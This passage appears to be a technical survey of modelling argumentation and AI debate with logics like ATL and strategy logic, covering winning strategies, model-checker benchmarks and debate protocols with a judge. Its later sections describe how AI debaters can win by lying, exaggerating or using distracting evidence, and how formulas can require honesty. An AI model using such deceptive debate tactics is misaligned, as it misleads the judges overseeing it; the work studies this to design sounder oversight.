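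The moves are "nothing" and, for every attack (x, y) in the framework, attack_xy, which puts forward x against y. The player whose turn it is must choose one of the attacks on the last argument, and may play "nothing" only if no such attack exists. The other player and the environment always play "nothing".

After a player makes the move attack_xy, that player's local state becomes x. The environment passes the turn to the other player, records x as the last argument, and adds (x, y) to the attacks seen. If all three play "nothing", the state stays the same from then on.

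Finally, the model needs propositions for the formulas to refer to. For each argument i, Pro_i is true when the proponent has just played i and it is the opponent's turn. Opp_i is true when the opponent has just played i and it is the proponent's turn.

Under σ₃, the debate about c runs as follows:

| Move | Proponent | Opponent | Turn | Last argument | Newly seen attack | True proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
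| (start) | c | empty | Opp | c | none | Pro_c |
| attack_dc | c | d | Pro | d | (d, c) | Opp_d |
| attack_ed | e | d | Opp | e | (e, d) | Pro_e |
| attack_fe | e | f | Pro | f | (f, e) | Opp_f |
| attack_gf | g | f | Opp | g | (g, f) | Pro_g |
| nothing | g | f | Opp | g | none | Pro_g |

The last row repeats forever. Under σ₁ the proponent plays attack_ef instead of attack_gf, and the opponent answers with attack_fe again. The set of attacks seen then stops growing, so the game returns to states it has already visited. This turns an infinite branch of the tree into a loop, and the whole tree for c reduces to 14 states.

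The player whose turn it is can always work out the complete state, because the other player's local state is the last argument. So the difficulties with hidden information don't arise in this model.

Keeping a record of the attacks seen adds states but has little effect. The available moves and the true propositions depend only on whose turn it is and what the last argument was, and the 14 states contain only 8 distinct combinations of these. In a larger framework, the same combination can occur with many different records, each of which counts as a separate state.

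### The grounded win

A strategy is a grounded winning strategy if it meets two conditions:

1. Every argument of the opponent's has exactly one reply.
2. Every exchange ends.

Together they mean that the proponent always has the last word. The first theorem states that the proponent has such a strategy exactly when this ATL formula is true in the initial state:

⟨⟨Pro⟩⟩F (⋁ᵢ AG Pro_i)

The symbol ⋁ᵢ means "for at least one argument i", and A, like the empty brackets ⟨⟨⟩⟩, means "in every continuation". So the formula means that the proponent can force the debate into a state where one of the proponent's arguments will remain the last word, whatever anyone does.

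Pro_i alone would be too weak, because Pro_c is true at the start, before the opponent can reply. AG Pro_i requires Pro_i to stay true, which happens only if the opponent has no attack on i, because an attack would pass the turn and make Pro_i false. The formula ranges over all arguments because different attacks may lead the debate to end on different arguments. ATL requires each temporal operator to have its own coalition brackets, and the A in front of G supplies them.

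The formula also depends on the rule that a player who can attack must do so. If the opponent could pass, he could keep passing instead of answering c. Because he could still play d at any time, c would never become a permanent last word, and the formula would be false even though c is in the grounded extension.

The backward algorithm shows why the proponent should answer f with g. P:e stands for any state in which the proponent has just played e, and O:f for any state in which the opponent has just played f. The only reachable states where the proponent already has a permanent last word are those of the form P:g.

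| Round | New states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | P:g | nothing attacks g |
| 1 | O:f | the proponent can play g |
| 2 | P:e | the opponent can only play f |
| 3 | O:d | the proponent can play e |
| 4 | P:c | the opponent can only play d |
| 5 | none | |

From O:f, playing g leads to a state that was added to the set before O:f, and playing e leads to one that was added after it. A player who always plays e stays in a winning position but never wins. The states P:f and O:e are never added to the set, because the opponent can always reply to f with g.

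Every second round adds an argument that the proponent can defend: g, then e, then c. Dung's procedure for computing the grounded extension adds the same arguments in the same order:

∅ → {g} → {e, g} → {c, e, g}

This is because an argument joins the extension when each of its attackers has an attacker already in the extension. Checking that condition in the game takes two rounds, one where the proponent chooses a reply and one where the opponent chooses an attack.

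#### Why the theorem holds

Suppose first that the proponent has a grounded winning strategy σ on the tree. The proponent can use the same replies in the game, so that every play follows one of the exchanges that σ allows. That exchange is finite, and σ has a reply to each of the opponent's arguments, so it ends with some argument y of the proponent's that nothing attacks. Both players then have only "nothing" left to play, the state repeats, and Pro_y stays true. This holds for every play, so the formula is true.

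Now suppose the formula is true. Then the proponent has a strategy that always leads to an argument the opponent can't attack. The resulting exchanges form a subtree of the tree in which the proponent answers every argument the opponent makes and every branch ends.

A strategy in the game can depend on the attacks so far, so the proponent could answer f with e the first time and with g the second time. On the tree, the proponent has to answer f the same way each time. But the backward algorithm uses only whose turn it is and what the last argument was, so whenever it shows that the proponent can win, it also produces a winning strategy with one fixed reply to each argument.

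#### When the proponent cannot win

If the formula is false, the opponent can stop the proponent from having the last word, but he may not be able to have it himself. In a debate about a, the players can only play a and b. Each has an attacker, so the debate never ends. In a debate about d, by contrast, the opponent can play e, the proponent can only reply with f, and the opponent finishes with g.

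To tell these cases apart, one can check a second formula with the roles reversed:

⟨⟨Opp⟩⟩F (⋁ᵢ AG Opp_i)

It is true for d, which the opponent can refute, and false for a, which remains unresolved. In *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher build the same three outcomes into the rules. One player tries to show that an argument is defeated, and the other tries to show that it is accepted. If neither has a winning strategy, the position is a draw and the argument is undecided.

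#### Doing without players

Grossi (2010), in *Doing Argumentation Theory in Modal Logic*, applies logic to an argument graph without turning it into a game between a proponent and an opponent. The graph itself is the model, with arguments as states and the attack relation in place of moves. A short formula expresses that a given set defends an argument, and Grossi uses it to define the grounded extension.

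That method is more direct for someone who only wants to know which arguments are acceptable. For AI debate, the translation by Jha and colleagues is a better starting point because it has explicit players and turns. One can restrict what a player may say or change the condition for winning, and run the check again.

### The admissible win

Under the grounded rule, an endless exchange counts as a failure for the proponent. Dung and colleagues also consider a more lenient standard, under which the proponent can win an endless exchange by meeting every attack. Jha and colleagues define an admissible winning strategy by two conditions:

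1. Every argument of the opponent's has exactly one reply.
2. No argument appears on both sides.

The second condition applies to all the exchanges the strategy allows, taken together, and prevents the proponent from relying on arguments that attack each other. Dung and colleagues prove that the assumptions behind the proponent's arguments in such a strategy form an admissible set, meaning one that doesn't attack itself and attacks everything that attacks it. Their arguments are built from assumptions, but the same idea applies to plain argument graphs.

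In the debate about c, the strategy σ₁ wins under this rule. The proponent uses c and e, and the opponent uses d and f. The strategy σ₃ also wins, but σ₂ still loses because the proponent has no reply to g.

Every grounded winning strategy is also an admissible one. To see why, suppose that some argument x appears on both sides. When the opponent plays x, the proponent has a reply, y. When the proponent plays x, the opponent can use the same y against it, so y appears on both sides too. The same is true of the proponent's reply to y, and so on. Following these arguments down the tree gives an exchange that never finishes. So if every exchange finishes, no argument can appear on both sides.

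#### The formula

For the admissible win, Jha and colleagues turn from ATL to strategy logic. Their second theorem states that the proponent has an admissible winning strategy exactly when this formula is true:

∃p ∀e (φ₁ ∧ φ₂)

φ₁ = ∀o G (⋀ᵢ ¬G Opp_i)

φ₂ = ⋀ᵢ (∃o F Pro_i → ∀o G ¬Opp_i)

The variables p, o and e stand for strategies of the proponent, the opponent and the environment. Each variable belongs to one player, so the formula doesn't need to show who plays which strategy. The environment has only one strategy, so ∀e makes no difference. The symbol ⋀ᵢ means "for every argument i".

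The first part, φ₁, means that the debate never gets stuck on one of the opponent's arguments. The second part, φ₂, requires the proponent to be consistent when the proponent's strategy p is fixed and the opponent's strategy varies. For each argument i, if some opponent strategy leads the proponent to use i, then no opponent strategy lets the opponent use i.

A small example shows why φ₂ has to compare different debates:

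- r: The bridge can carry the truck.
- x: The bridge dates from before 1950, when builders used brittle steel.
- y: The bridge dates from after 1950, when builders used weak bolts.

Both x and y attack r, and they attack each other. Suppose the proponent answers x with y, and y with x. If the opponent opens with x, the debate runs r, x, y, x, y and so on, so the proponent uses r and y while the opponent uses only x. If the opponent opens with y, the debate runs r, y, x, y, x and so on, so the proponent uses r and x while the opponent uses only y.

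In each debate, every attack gets a reply and no argument appears on both sides. But the proponent dates the bridge differently depending on the objection, and you can see this only by comparing the two debates. This strategy fails under φ₂ because the proponent uses y against one opponent strategy and the opponent uses y when following another. That is the correct result, since the argument r belongs to no admissible set.

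This kind of consistency matters for AI debate because a judge who reads a single transcript can't see how a debater would have answered a different objection. A grounded win already guarantees this consistency, since a grounded winning strategy is always admissible.

#### Why ATL seems too weak

ATL evaluates ⟨⟨Pro⟩⟩F and ⟨⟨Pro⟩⟩G by testing each play separately, so it can't compare how the same proponent strategy does against different opponents. Nesting the brackets doesn't help, because evaluating the inner brackets discards the strategy chosen for the outer ones. Jha and colleagues think it unlikely that ATL can express the admissible condition, but they don't prove that it can't.

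Complexity theory gives a strong reason to agree with them. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some admissible set is NP-complete. An ATL formula about this game can't distinguish between two states with the same turn and the same last argument, so one can evaluate it on a reduced game with at most two states per argument. This takes polynomial time if the formula isn't too long. If, given any framework, one could quickly write a short ATL formula for the admissible condition, one could solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. This argument doesn't rule out an extremely long ATL formula that expresses the condition.

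Like the equilibrium formula, the strategy-logic formula lies outside the one-goal fragment, because φ₂ uses the same strategy p in several goals.

### The ideal win

Under the admissible rule, if two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks them, a proponent can defend either one by repeating it forever. The grounded and ideal rules accept neither argument, though the ideal rule is less strict than the grounded rule in some other cases.

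*Notes taken from 'Computing ideal sceptical argumentation'* (2007), a summary of a paper by Dung, Mancarella and Toni, uses the example of a jury to show why a stricter standard than admissibility can be necessary. Different jurors may hold different admissible sets of beliefs, but a guilty verdict must come from sceptical reasoning. An ideal set is an admissible set contained in every preferred set, where a preferred set is an admissible set that can't be enlarged without losing admissibility. The largest ideal set always contains the grounded extension and may contain more.

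In the game, an ideal winning strategy has to meet two conditions:

1. It is an admissible winning strategy.
2. None of the arguments that the opponent can play against it has an admissible winning strategy of its own.

The ideal rule differs from the grounded rule on argument a. The proponent can answer b with a every time, so the debate never ends and a isn't in the grounded extension. But nobody could defend b if it were the root, because the other player could use b against itself and b would then appear on both sides. So the proponent has an ideal winning strategy for a, and the largest ideal set in the example is {a, c, e, g}.

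Both σ₁ and σ₃ are ideal winning strategies for c. The opponent's arguments are d and f, and neither has an admissible defence. No one can defend f against g, and defending d against e requires f, which g attacks.

The third theorem is about this standard. One way to express the condition in strategy logic is to add a third part to the admissible formula:

∃p ∀e (φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃)

φ₃ = ∀o G ((⋁ᵢ Opp_i) → ¬ψ)

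ψ = ∃o [∀p G (⋀ᵢ ¬G Pro_i) ∧ ⋀ᵢ (∃p F Opp_i → ∀p G ¬Pro_i)]

The formula ψ is the admissible condition with the players' roles reversed. It is true just after the opponent plays an argument that he could defend against anything the proponent does. The quantifiers inside ψ replace the strategies chosen earlier, so the proponent no longer has to follow the original strategy p. The part φ₃ requires that the opponent never gets to play an argument he could defend in this way.

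The grounded standard fits AI debate best of the three because real debates have a turn limit, so no debater can win by answering attacks forever. Under a limit, a debater following σ₁ would just keep repeating that the report is genuine until time ran out, even though they could have ended the dispute with the inspector's confirmation.

### Acceptable does not mean true

If the proponent can win, the root argument is acceptable under the chosen standard, given the arguments and attacks in the graph, but its conclusion may still be false.

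Logic alone shows that a claim can meet the admissible standard and still be false. Dung and colleagues give an example in which two parties agree on a set of background beliefs. One party can defend a claim p by assuming q and denying t, while the other can defend not-p by assuming not-p and t. Each can answer every attack, so both p and not-p are admissible, although at most one of them is true. They call the standard credulous for that reason.

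The grounded and ideal standards never accept two arguments that attack each other, but their verdicts still depend on the graph being right. For example, the printed list omits the attack from e to d. A model checker using that list would report that the proponent can't defend c, which is correct for the list as printed. Adding the missing pair reverses the verdict without any change in the facts about the bridge.

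False arguments can also enter the graph. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) describes debates in which the participants build the framework together as they speak. Fan and Toni note that participants may be untruthful and may introduce rules they have made up. In their view, a belief's acceptability indicates that the participants may legitimately uphold it, which is a weaker claim than that the belief is true.

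The winning strategy may be dishonest even when the root argument is true, as in the decorative beam example. Suppose the report really is a forgery and the inspector is lying, so f is true while e and g are false. The grounded formula is still true for c, but the strategy that makes it true consists of two lies, and a proponent who truthfully calls the report a forgery loses.

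## How large a debate the tools can check

The debates about the bridge had at most seven arguments. Jha and colleagues tested how far their translation scales beyond that. They tested the grounded rule with MCMAS, an open-source model checker for systems of interacting agents, and the admissible and ideal rules with MCMAS-SLK, a variant that handles part of strategy logic.

### The 2019 experiments

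The test debates were random graphs in which each argument had probability p of attacking any other. For every size, Jha and colleagues generated ten sparse frameworks, with p below 0.5, and ten dense ones, with p of 0.5 or more. Each run was limited to 1,800 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory. For comparison, they also tested top-ranked solvers from a 2017 argumentation competition.

These are the average times in seconds for the grounded rule, where the dedicated solver was CoQuiAAS:

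| Arguments | MCMAS, sparse | MCMAS, dense | CoQuiAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 12 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 618 | 1,532 | 0.005 |
| 80 | 1,683 | timed out | 0.006 |

On sparse frameworks of 80 arguments, MCMAS took about 300,000 times as long as CoQuiAAS. Even in these frameworks, where p is 0.25, each argument has about 20 attackers, probably far more than in most human debates.

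For the dense frameworks, the agreement between the two programs is only weak evidence that the translation works. The grounded extension is empty unless some argument has no attacker. In a dense framework of 20 arguments, the chance of this is below 1 in 26,000, and it is smaller in larger frameworks. So the right answer was almost certainly "no" in every dense test. At 60 arguments, MCMAS took 25 minutes on average, though a quick check that every argument has an attacker would have given the same answer.

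The strategy-logic formulas were much harder to check:

| Arguments | Attacks | Admissible rule | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | sparse | 0.17 s | 0.21 s |
| 6 | dense | 123 s | 132 s |
| 8 | sparse | 0.35 s | 0.37 s |
| 8 | dense | 275 s | out of memory |
| 10 | sparse or dense | out of memory | out of memory |

The dedicated solvers took less than 0.01 seconds for the admissible rule and about 0.06 seconds for the ideal rule.

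### Where the time and memory went

On the sparse frameworks of 80 arguments, MCMAS spent 94% of its time generating the reachable states and only 98 seconds evaluating the formula. The runs that timed out did so before MCMAS began evaluating the formula.

There are so many states because each one includes the set of attacks seen so far. Suppose the opponent can raise either of two objections to a claim, and the proponent has one reply that answers both. The opponent then has two possible objections to that reply, the proponent has one answer to both, and so on for 26 rounds. This framework has only 79 arguments and 104 attacks, and every debate ends with the same argument. But the translation creates 2²⁶ (about 67 million) states for that ending, because each sequence of objections produces a different set of attacks.

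This growth is called state explosion. MCMAS already uses a standard defence against it, storing sets of states as binary decision diagrams. These are compressed graphs in which a single condition, such as "d has attacked c", can represent millions of states. However, García de Blas García-Alcaide notes that a diagram's size depends heavily on the order of its variables. For some functions, the diagram grows linearly with the number of variables under a good order and exponentially under a bad one.

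Games described by short programs are already hard to check in the worst case, and hiding some information makes them harder. For players without memory who see only part of the state, the complexity of checking ATL rises from Δ₂P to P^NEXP-complete, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026). P^NEXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

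MCMAS-SLK had a different bottleneck. It generated the reachable states for ten arguments in well under a second, then ran out of memory while checking the formula. The formula gets longer with each added argument, and it compares whole strategies. Even if a reply could depend only on the last argument, ten arguments with seven attackers each would allow 7¹⁰ strategies, or about 280 million.

### Why 160 states are enough for 80 arguments

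Checking the grounded formula doesn't require the record of attacks, because the legal moves and the propositions depend only on whose turn it is and what the last argument was. States that share both form a group. Within a group, the same propositions are true and the same moves are legal, and each move leads to the same next group whatever the record contains. So if a set S consists of whole groups, so does Pre(A, S), the set of states from which A can force the next state to be in S. The backward algorithm starts from the propositions and uses only Pre and operations such as "not" and "or", so every set it computes consists of whole groups. It can therefore treat each group as a single state and still get the right answer.

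With two possible turns and n possible last arguments, there are at most 2n groups, or 160 for 80 arguments. Each attack gives at most two transitions, one for each player who might use it, so even if all 80 arguments attacked one another and themselves, there would be only 12,800 transitions. Checking the formula on a game of this size takes a few million elementary steps, which a modern computer should finish in seconds at most. The question is therefore easy to compute, and the long running times in 2019 came from how the translation represents the debate.

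This derivation doesn't automatically apply to the strategy-logic formulas. They compare how one strategy does in several debates, and that strategy may depend on the record. Removing the record might rule out the only strategy that works.

This can't happen with the admissible formula, for a separate reason. Suppose the proponent has an admissible winning strategy that answers some argument x differently depending on the record. The proponent can instead choose one of the replies it uses against x and always give that one, and do the same for every other argument of the opponent's. The new strategy uses only arguments that the old one used, so the opponent can only make attacks that the old strategy already answered. The proponent therefore still has a reply to every attack, and still no argument appears on both sides.

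The opponent doesn't need the record either. Against fixed replies, the shortest route to any argument never repeats a position, so the opponent can follow it by looking only at the last argument. The smaller game therefore gives the right answer for the admissible formula too, although the problem remains NP-complete. The ideal formula introduces new strategies in the middle of a debate, so it would need a separate proof.

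### Rules that depend on the past

The reduction works because the rules of this game ignore everything before the last argument. Other debate protocols may need states that contain more information:

| Rule | What the state must add | Maximum states for 80 arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the last argument | nothing | 160 |
| The same, with a limit of 20 further turns | a turn counter | 1,680 |
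| The same, but nobody may reuse an argument | the set of arguments used | about 5 × 10²⁵ |

The turn counter adds little computation because it also shows whose turn it is. The ban on reuse adds much more, and a better encoding is unlikely to fix this in general, because the ban turns the debate into generalised geography, a game in which two players take turns moving through a graph without revisiting a node. Deciding who can win that game is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

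*Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines* (Hunter, 2014) analyses debates in which players can't repeat themselves. Black and Hunter had already shown that a finite state machine can represent all the finite debates that a finite set of dialogue rules allows from a given start. The paper gives an algorithm for building the machine. Each state records whose turn it is, the private arguments each player still holds, and everything they have said publicly. When a player uses an argument, it is removed from their private arguments.

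Hunter's program then unfolds the machine into a tree of possible debates and applies minimax. A finished debate scores 1 if the first player's goal argument is in the grounded extension of the public arguments, and 0 otherwise. Working backwards, the program takes the highest score where the first player moves and the lowest where the second does. In one example, the first player can argue for only one of two goals, and the opponent has a counterargument to just one of them, so minimax selects the other goal.

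The tests divided 20 arguments randomly between two players, with 100 runs per setting. With about 10 attacks per player, every run finished, taking 0.27 seconds on average. With about 18, the median was only 0.23 seconds, but 30 runs reached the 100-second limit while the program was still building the machine. At that setting, the machines averaged only 19 states and 48 transitions, while the trees had almost 3,000 nodes because a tree repeats a state for every route that leads to it. The backward algorithm for ATL could work on the machine directly and process each transition once.

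### Choosing what to reveal

Hunter's minimax analysis uses both players' private arguments, but a real debater may not know what the opponent is holding back. Revealing an argument can also help the opponent. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, give the example of a murder suspect who says that someone stole his ID card, which the police found near the scene. He later says he was at a facility at the time of the murder. The facility admits nobody without an ID card, so his alibi undermines his claim that the card was stolen.

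The paper also has a more abstract example, which fits the bridge. The proponent has two arguments that the bridge can carry the truck:

- An equally heavy truck crossed it yesterday.
- A plaque shows that builders replaced the bridge in 1970, so it is modern enough.

The opponent knows that bridges from 1970 contain steel that turns brittle in frost, and today is freezing. The opponent can't use this knowledge if the proponent mentions only yesterday's crossing, because nobody has established when the bridge was built. If the proponent also brings up the plaque, the opponent can use the date to block the conclusion. In another of the paper's examples, though, the proponent wins only by revealing an extra argument that blocks one of the opponent's premises.

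In the formal version, both players know the facts and some of the rules of inference, and each also has private rules. On each turn, a player adds some private rules to the public ones so that the combined set supports their side. Working out what a given set of rules supports takes linear time, but Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether some selection of private rules would succeed is NP-complete. This problem arises within a single turn and involves only the public rules and the player's own, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to guess the opponent's rules.

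A game with few states can still be very large for a model checker. For example, a player with 30 private rules could have about a billion moves in a single state.

### Newer checkers

Tools have improved since 2019. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) introduced a model checker from Imperial College London for ATL*, the larger logic that can combine temporal goals. One of its modes assumes that every play ends, as a debate with a turn limit does. The checker can then track progress towards the goal with an ordinary finite automaton, which is much simpler than the automata needed for endless plays.

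The main benchmark is a game in which two players share a counter. At each step, each player either adds one or waits, and the game stops after a fixed number of steps. The checker determines whether one player can force the counter to its maximum. A version that stores states individually took more than 27 hours on nearly 500,000 states. A version that uses binary decision diagrams handled more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half, and its memory use peaked below 500 MB. The computer had 16 GB of memory, as in the 2019 tests.

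Checking a debate with 3 million states may take longer than these results suggest, because the counter game is very regular and its states may compress much better than a debate's. The number of arguments that fit within 3 million states also depends on the debate's rules. If nobody may reuse an argument, a debate with just 18 arguments can have up to 2.4 million states.

The 2025 tool also has a solver for endless plays, which Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared with the version of MCMAS for one-goal strategy logic. They tested both on a scheduling problem in which several processes compete for a shared resource. On a model with 257 states, the new solver took 21 seconds and MCMAS took almost 17 hours. Some of this difference may come from the formulas, which don't have the same meaning in the thesis behind the tool. The formula for MCMAS means that the scheduler can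 prevent every process from waiting forever. The formula for the new solver means that each process can keep itself from waiting forever, possibly by giving up its request.

Long formulas are still a problem. On a model with only about 1,000 states, the finite-play mode handled a goal with 18 nested targets, but with 19 the tools that translate the goal into an automaton ran out of resources. A debate might reach this limit if winning required a long sequence of separate achievements.

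The most realistic test was a cybersecurity game in which two defenders protect five servers from an attacker. The checker handled versions with more than a million states in under an hour. It also found the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee that no server remains compromised after ten steps. This was between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders assess suspicious activity. A similar search could find the smallest number of turns a debater needs to force a win.

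The defenders are supposed to have limited information, but the tool assumes that players see everything. To compensate, the model allows drastic actions only after the defenders have observed enough suspicious signs. A strategy can still use the attacker's true position to choose among the permitted actions, so real defenders might need a larger budget.

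## Writing "the honest debater wins" as a formula

A faster model checker helps check whether honesty wins only if the formula mentions honesty. The formulas for argument graphs concern which side runs out of replies, so they would be the same if every argument were a lie. A model of an AI debate has to represent the correct answer, a judge who picks the winner, and debaters who may or may not tell the truth.

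### Debate games

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey model a debate as a game with a fact of the matter and a judge:

1. Chance picks a world, and both debaters see it along with the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments that the rules permit, until the rules end the debate.
4. The judge performs one experiment, which reveals something about the world. The choice of experiment depends on what the debaters have said.
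5. Each debater gets a score, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher score becomes the outcome.

The debate error is the distance between the outcome and the true answer. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero in every possible world whenever the debaters' strategies form an equilibrium. This definition concerns only the answers, so supporting the right answer with bad arguments still counts as a success.

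Kovařík and Carey prove most of their results for a simple case called feature debate. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is the value of some function of them. Each debater reveals N features. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly, and debaters score better the closer their answer is to the judge's final estimate. Debaters cannot lie about a feature, which Kovařík and Carey justify by assuming that the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then check and punish it.

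Even with these rules, a wrong answer can win. If the question depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without help. With just one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible in the worst world, and can average ½ over all worlds. The paper describes three ways this can happen, which we can illustrate with the bolts of a bridge:

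- **Unfair questions:** Are all ten bolts sound? Suppose that they are, that the judge gives each bolt a 50% chance of being sound, and that each debater can reveal five facts. The honest debater shows five sound bolts, while the liar reveals irrelevant facts. The judge ends up with a probability of 1/32 that all ten are sound.
- **Unstable debates:** Is the number of sound bolts odd? The judge's estimate stays at ½ until someone reveals the last bolt. Unless one debater can reveal all of them, the best answer for both debaters is ½, which is always wrong.
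- **Distracting evidence:** The liar reveals a rare defect that would make the bridge unsafe. The honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally rare repair that fixes it. With enough defects of this kind, the liar can use up the whole debate.

Debate works better when the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. Their weights, measured as log odds, then add up, so each debater presents the strongest evidence first and the speaking order doesn't matter. But the lie can still win a short debate. Suppose the truth has five points in its favour, each of weight 1, and the lie has two, of weights 2 and 1. All the evidence together favours the truth by 5 to 3. If each debater has only two turns, the judge hears evidence of total weight 2 for the truth and 3 for the lie.

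Kovařík and Carey also show that if reversing the order in which optimal debaters speak changes their scores a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The two orders lead the judge to different final estimates, at most one of which can be right. This test doesn't require knowing the true answer.

### Completeness and soundness

Suppose that Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. The modeller gives each possible world its own initial state, and labels the states of that world with the proposition "true" if the claim is true there. The labels win_A and win_B mark the finished debates that each side has won. The two requirements are then:

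Completeness: true → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F win_A

Soundness: ¬true → ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F win_B

Each is easy to satisfy alone. A judge who always sides with Alice satisfies completeness, and one who always sides with Bob satisfies soundness.

Both formulas have to hold in every initial state, because a single state tests only one of them. Each formula is an implication, which is automatically true when its first half is false, so completeness is tested only in states where the claim is true, and soundness only in states where it is false.

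The two formulas can be combined if the debaters take turns, see everything and always finish with one winner. In such a game, exactly one of them can force a win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, build their definition of debate on the same fact. They write the condition for each side as an alternating chain of "for every move" and "there is a reply", and the two chains are complementary. Someone can always force a win, and the protocol is correct if it is always the right person. The combined formula is:

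⟨⟨A⟩⟩F win_A ↔ true

If a debate can go on forever, the two formulas should stay separate, because Bob may be able to stop Alice from winning without being able to win himself.

### A complete example

Li and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a claim that counts as true if most published papers on it are correct and support it. A version with three sub-claims is small enough to check by hand.

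Three engineers have inspected the bridge, and Alice claims that most of them approved it. Both debaters know how each engineer voted. The judge doesn't, and has time to phone only one of them. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice reports how each engineer voted. At least two of the three votes she reports have to be approvals, since otherwise she would contradict her own claim.
2. Bob chooses an engineer.
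3. The judge phones that engineer. Alice wins if she reported that vote correctly, and Bob wins if she didn't.

Let t be the true votes and z the votes Alice reports, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. For example, t = 110 means the first two engineers approved the bridge and the third refused. There are eight possible values of t, but only four of z: 111, 110, 101 and 011.

| Stage | What the state records | Who moves | Number of states |
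|---|---|---|---|
| Start | t | Alice | 8 |
| After Alice's report | t and z | Bob | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| After Bob's choice | t, z and the chosen engineer | nobody | 32 × 3 = 96 |

The game has 136 states in total. The backward algorithm gives the following results for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F win_A and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F win_B:

| Round | States added for Alice | States added for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| start | 48 endings where her report was right | 48 endings where her report was wrong |
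| 1 | 4 states where z = t | 28 states where z differs from t |
| 2 | 4 initial states with at least two approvals | 4 initial states with at most one approval |
| total | 56 | 80 |

In round 1, it is Bob's turn, and he needs just one engineer whose vote Alice got wrong. She can therefore be sure of winning only if all three phone calls would confirm her report, so z has to equal t.

In round 2, it is Alice's turn. If t = 110, she can report 110, which leads to a state she wins. If t = 100, she can't report the true votes, because they contradict her claim. Each of the reports open to her contains at least one error:

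| Alice's report when t = 100 | Engineers Bob can choose to win |
|---|---|
| 111 | second or third |
| 110 | second |
| 101 | third |
| 011 | any of the three |

Alice can therefore force a win in exactly the four worlds where most engineers approved the bridge, and Bob can in the other four. Both formulas hold in all eight initial states. Bob's strategy depends on knowing the votes, because otherwise he would have to guess whom the judge should phone.

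### When the winning strategy is a lie

In this game, Alice's only winning strategy is to report the true votes. But ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F win_A only requires that she have some winning strategy, so a small change to the rules can make the formula true because she can win by misreporting the votes.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses if her conclusion depends too heavily on individual sub-claims. With three engineers, a strict version of this rule would make her lose whenever she reports only two approvals, since one error would overturn her claim. Soundness still holds, but completeness fails for 110, 101 and 011, because Alice loses at once if she truthfully reports the two approvals, and if she reports three, Bob wins by choosing the engineer who refused.

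Li and colleagues accept this kind of failure. They prove completeness only for claims that Alice can break down without violating the rule, and a formula for their protocol needs the same condition:

(true ∧ stable) → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F win_A

Here "stable" marks the worlds in which such a breakdown exists. With the three engineers, the only true world with this label is 111.

Now suppose that a designer wants to restore completeness in the other three worlds by being more lenient. Alice still has to report three approvals, but Bob now names two engineers and wins only if she was wrong about both. The results are:

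| Engineers who approved | If Alice reports the true votes | If Alice reports three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | she wins | (the same report) |
| 2 | she loses | she wins |
| 1 or 0 | (not allowed, contradicts her claim) | she loses |

Both formulas again hold in all eight initial states, and the debate always gives the right verdict on the claim. But in three of the four worlds where the claim is true, Alice can win only by lying about one engineer. A designer who looked only at the model checker's output would approve these rules, and training under them would reward exaggeration.

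### Making the formula require honesty

The simplest solution is to build honesty into the model. The modeller adds a proposition "lied" that becomes true when Alice makes a false statement and then stays true. In this example it needs no extra states, because each state after her report already records both t and z. The completeness formula becomes:

true → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F (win_A ∧ ¬lied)

This holds in all eight initial states of the original game. Under the lenient rules, it fails for 110, 101 and 011. Checking the old formula with Alice's false statements removed from her legal moves gives the same result.

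The restriction should apply only to the debater whose honesty we are testing. If Alice also had to be honest in the soundness check, she would have no legal report in a world where most engineers refused, and Bob would never have to catch a lie. Feature debates restrict both sides this way, so they show what a debater can do by selecting facts but not what happens when a debater makes them up.

#### False statements and insincere ones

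The modeller must also decide what counts as a lie. The label above compares statements with the facts, but a label could also compare them with the speaker's beliefs. *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) studies players who use false or inaccurate arguments to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) gives each player a set of beliefs written as rules, and calls a player honest if every claim they make follows from those beliefs in the way the paper requires.

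In the 2013 example, a prosecutor has a witness who saw the suspect at night, and the defence objects that it was too dark to see. The prosecutor replies that the witness saw the suspect under the light of the victim's apartment, although the prosecutor knows the light was broken. This reply is dishonest because the prosecutor's beliefs don't support it.

Sakama proves that an honest player wins if that player knows everything the opponent knows and more. This doesn't settle whether honesty wins in AI debate, where the two debaters are usually equally well informed. Sakama's definition of honesty also allows a player to hold false beliefs, so a model that uses it has to represent what each debater believes as well as what is true.

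#### Naming the strategy

A formula with "lied" only requires that some honest strategy wins. That strategy might depend on an extremely clever selection of true statements. Strategy logic can express the stronger requirement that one particular strategy wins. If h is the strategy that the protocol prescribes for an honest Alice, and k the one for an honest Bob, the two formulas are:

true → ∀y (Alice, h)(Bob, y) F win_A

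¬true → ∀x (Alice, x)(Bob, k) F win_B

Only the opponent's strategy has a quantifier. The modeller supplies h and k.

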